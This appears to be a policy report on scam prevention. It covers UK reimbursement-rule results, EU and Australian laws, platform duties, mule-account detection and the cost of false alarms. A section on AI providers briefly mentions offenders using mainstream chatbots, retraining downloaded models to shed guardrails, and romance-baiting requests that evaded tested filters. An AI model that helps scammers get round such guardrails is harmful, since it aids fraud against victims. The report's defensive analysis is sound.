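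Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, covers the first year. The monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%.

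Frontier Economics takes this pattern as evidence that the rule worked, since the firms with the most to lose improved the most. That is plausible, and the firms said the rule had prompted or sped up their investment. But firms that have an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

The larger uncertainty is how much fraud, if any, the rule has shifted to payments to accounts abroad, which it does not cover. Losses from scams using those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, the annual benefits and costs would be as follows.

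| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scams | +73 |
| Estimated fall in scams that victims have yet to report | +18 |
| Increase in scams paid to accounts abroad | −39 |
| Banks' additional costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit | −4 to +8 |

Even on this pessimistic assumption, displacement would cancel less than half of the £91 million reduction. The rule would have prevented a good deal of fraud but cost about as much as it saved. Frontier Economics expects the true benefit to be higher, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator's announcement, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, gives only the more favourable net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, which excludes displacement.

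Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which banks do not have to refund under the rule, grew from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years. They had been rising since mid-2023, so the rule explains at most part of the growth.

The evaluation also ended too early to show whether the improvement lasts. According to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026), banks refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most since the rule began. Some of those refunds were probably for older scams, because investment fraud can take a year or more to be discovered, but the increase could also mean that fraud is rising again.

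So far there is little sign that guaranteed refunds make people careless or encourage false claims, as critics had warned. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had ignored the required precautions, and 0.5% because the customer was lying. Some banks told the evaluators they suspected more false claims than they could prove. Many victims do not know about the rule. In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator, over a third said they had received nothing back, and around half of those had never asked.

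### Platforms and phone companies

Banks see a scam only when the victim is about to pay. In Britain, 69% of these scams start on online platforms and 12% with calls or texts, but they account for 30% and 31% of the money lost. Scams that start by phone are therefore fewer but much larger on average. The British refund rule doesn't require platforms or phone companies to contribute.

Platforms could act earlier than a bank can. Removing one advertisement may protect everyone who would have seen it, without delaying any customer's payment. But offenders replace accounts quickly. Researchers spent about $5,000 on some 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers, then helped Twitter find millions more like them. Right after Twitter purged these accounts, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought were already suspended when they arrived. Two weeks later the share had fallen to 50%, and prices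 had not changed. A single purge has little lasting effect, so platforms need a reason to keep removing accounts.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation is meant to provide one. Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, banks must refund customers who paid someone posing as their bank, provided the customer tells the bank and the police. If an online platform knew it was hosting the fraudulent content and left it up, it must compensate the bank. Platforms therefore have good reason to act on reports, but much less reason to look for fraud that nobody has reported.

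The regulation is close to becoming law. EU governments adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026), and Parliament's final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Ecovis (*RegRally Insights*, 2026) expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication, which would be well into 2028. PwC Legal notes that they will also cover phone companies, web hosts and makers of mobile devices.

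Australia has gone further with a single law that will require banks, phone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams. Most of these duties start on March 31, 2027, according to *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from ASIC, the country's financial regulator. A single ombudsman will hear victims' complaints about companies in all three sectors. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts the maximum penalty at A$50 million per violation and says victims will be able to sue. Draft rules from May 2026 would also give victims automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000.

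Dividing compensation among banks, platforms and phone companies may be harder than it appears from the law. Galvin and Kiley, in *Scams Prevention Framework codes and rules*, expect most victims to ask only their bank for compensation, without helping it identify the platform or phone company that carried the first message. The bank would then have to trace the scam back to that company or pay the whole amount. There will be no evidence of how this works in practice until the duties have been in force for some time.

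Sender registration is a simpler duty for phone companies. Only an approved organization may send texts that display its name, so a scammer can no longer make a message appear under "MyBank". Good writing cannot replace that forged identity. Registration would not stop the "wrong number" texts that open many romance scams, because those are supposed to come from a stranger.

### What AI providers can stop

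A company that runs a chatbot can close an account immediately and tighten its guardrails for all users at once. Hughes and colleagues found that most criminals who adopted AI used mainstream products rather than tools built for crime, which gives these companies many opportunities to intervene. Guardrails had frustrated many of the forum users in the study.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on accounts they have banned for misuse. These can show how offenders use a model, but the number of bans is a poor measure of fraud prevented because it rises when a company looks harder. A banned user may also be back within the hour under a new email address, since a chatbot account costs little to replace and the user loses no deposit when it closes. A ban is more disruptive to an offender who has built a service around one model and has paying customers waiting.

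Downloadable models limit what any provider can achieve. Once someone downloads a model, its developer cannot withdraw that copy or see how people use it. Users can also retrain it cheaply, and Hughes and colleagues describe a way to do this on consumer hardware. They distinguish between harm that takes specialist effort and harm that a public product makes possible "out of the box". Guardrails on commercial models mostly prevent out-of-the-box harm, which still matters because many offenders have neither the skill nor the patience for specialist work.

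Much of the help a scammer needs also looks harmless. Translating a friendly message into Norwegian is a normal request, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed romance-baiting because it looked harmless too. A provider would do better to look for patterns across accounts, such as 200 users on the same network who all pose as wealthy women in the beauty industry, but it would have to examine many innocent conversations to find them.

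Providers also cannot see payments as banks can, so they cannot tell whether a conversation led to one. Unlike British banks, they do not owe the victim anything if it did. But their records could help others act. If a scammer asks a chatbot to polish payment instructions, for example, the text may contain the number of a mule account that a bank could freeze the same day.

### When customers make their own forgeries

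Shutting down sellers achieves little where customers can produce the fakes themselves. Students would still have chatbots if every essay mill closed, and employees can make fake receipts with an image generator instead of buying them from a forger. The universities and employers that accept these essays and receipts have to change what they check.

An examiner can ask a student to explain the essay in person. In other cases, checking a separate record, such as a card payment or a registered research question, is safer than judging whether something is forged by how it looks. The EU's payment rules require such a check for every bank transfer. The bank must compare the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. This check can still fail if the scammer has prepared the victim to expect a different name.

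Paper mills still sell something a chatbot cannot supply, so they are still worth pursuing. The best target is probably the editor who cooperates with them, because a publisher can remove that editor without asking police for help or burdening honest authors. Better software for detecting AI text would not stop editors from cooperating with mills.

### When organizers need brokers and bank accounts

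Scam companies can write their own messages but still need outside services to move money and buy data. Hardly anyone uses the large marketplaces for these services honestly, so police can close a market in stolen data without cutting off ordinary customers. A bank that blocks cryptocurrency purchases, by contrast, will inconvenience many people who are investing their own money.

Action against one market loses much of its effect when trade quickly moves to a rival. The sanctions on Xinbi were meant to address this by covering its backup services and seizing money as well as channels. The software company's campaign against counterfeiters suggests that authorities would also have to go after each replacement as it appears. Fifteen sales organizations and a few banks were manageable to watch, but more than 30 Telegram markets competing for the same sellers would take much more effort.

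Individual brokers may be harder to replace than the sites they use. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that their map of the forum Dread could help police choose targets, since the small group of users active in several stages of fraud wrote almost half of the content. But users who post often may not be essential to other people's deals. Police would need to know whose absence would stop those deals, and payment records or private messages could show this better than post counts.

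Enforcement at cash-out has a different advantage because it does not depend on how the offender made the forgery. A mule account looks much the same to a bank whether a person or an LLM persuaded the victim. He and Loh argue that their method, which looks for recipients with many suspicious payers, could even be public, because a fraudster would need many more receiving accounts to avoid it. By contrast, a detector that searches for typical AI phrases loses its value once offenders know which phrases to avoid.

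For organized scams, the most promising combination is to hold suspicious payments before they leave the victim's bank, make the receiving bank pay for losses that pass through mule accounts, and pursue the launderers and marketplaces that supply replacement accounts. AI companies and platforms can reduce the number of victims who reach the point of sending money.

### Who pays for mistakes

Scams are rare among payments, so even an accurate system stops mostly honest ones. Suppose that 100 of a million payments are scams, and that a bank's software catches 80 of them but also stops one in every thousand honest payments. It would stop about 1,000 honest payments, more than twelve for each scam it catches.

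He and Loh give examples of honest people whom a single warning sign would flag, such as families who share a phone. Their method, which checks where the flagged accounts' payments converge, made far fewer such mistakes in one test, but up to one in eleven of the accounts it identified was still innocent. A false alarm does much more harm when it closes the account that receives someone's salary, or leads to a student being accused of using a chatbot, than when it delays a payment by a day. Measures based on weaker evidence should therefore be easier to reverse.

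European law already separates the decision to refund an unauthorized payment from the later decision about who bears the loss. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) summarizes the case of a Polish woman who entered her banking details on a fake site and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that a bank must refund such a payment by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. The bank can try to recover the money later, but it has to prove gross negligence.

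Companies may also protect themselves by refusing whole groups of customers. EFF, a digital rights organization, objected that card companies' blanket ban on certain online pharmacies shut out regulated ones that require a prescription, while rogue sellers kept their accounts by lying about their business. This is a problem for the payment campaign against spam, because the ban hurt honest sellers most. The Digital Economy Council of Australia's *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) similarly argues that the draft duties for Australian banks would entrench "debanking", the refusal to serve particular businesses. The council has an interest in this argument because its industry wants bank accounts, but in comments to Frontier Economics, some British banks also raised the possibility of dropping riskier customers.

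Banks, platforms and AI companies could catch more fraud by pooling what they know about the same person, but this would create a detailed record of that person's purchases, contacts and private conversations. That surveillance is a harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Often a bank needs only a suspected mule's account number, which reveals much less than the whole chat.

The financial burden is also uneven. Refund costs fell or barely changed for most of the British firms that Frontier Economics examined, but rose by 2.6% of revenue at one. Smaller firms have less income over which to spread the cost of fraud software, so a rule meant to weaken large criminal organizations could also favor large banks. Universities and journals have no refund scheme to share their costs. A forger who saves an hour by using a chatbot may add an hour of work for the examiner or volunteer reviewer who has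 to check the result.
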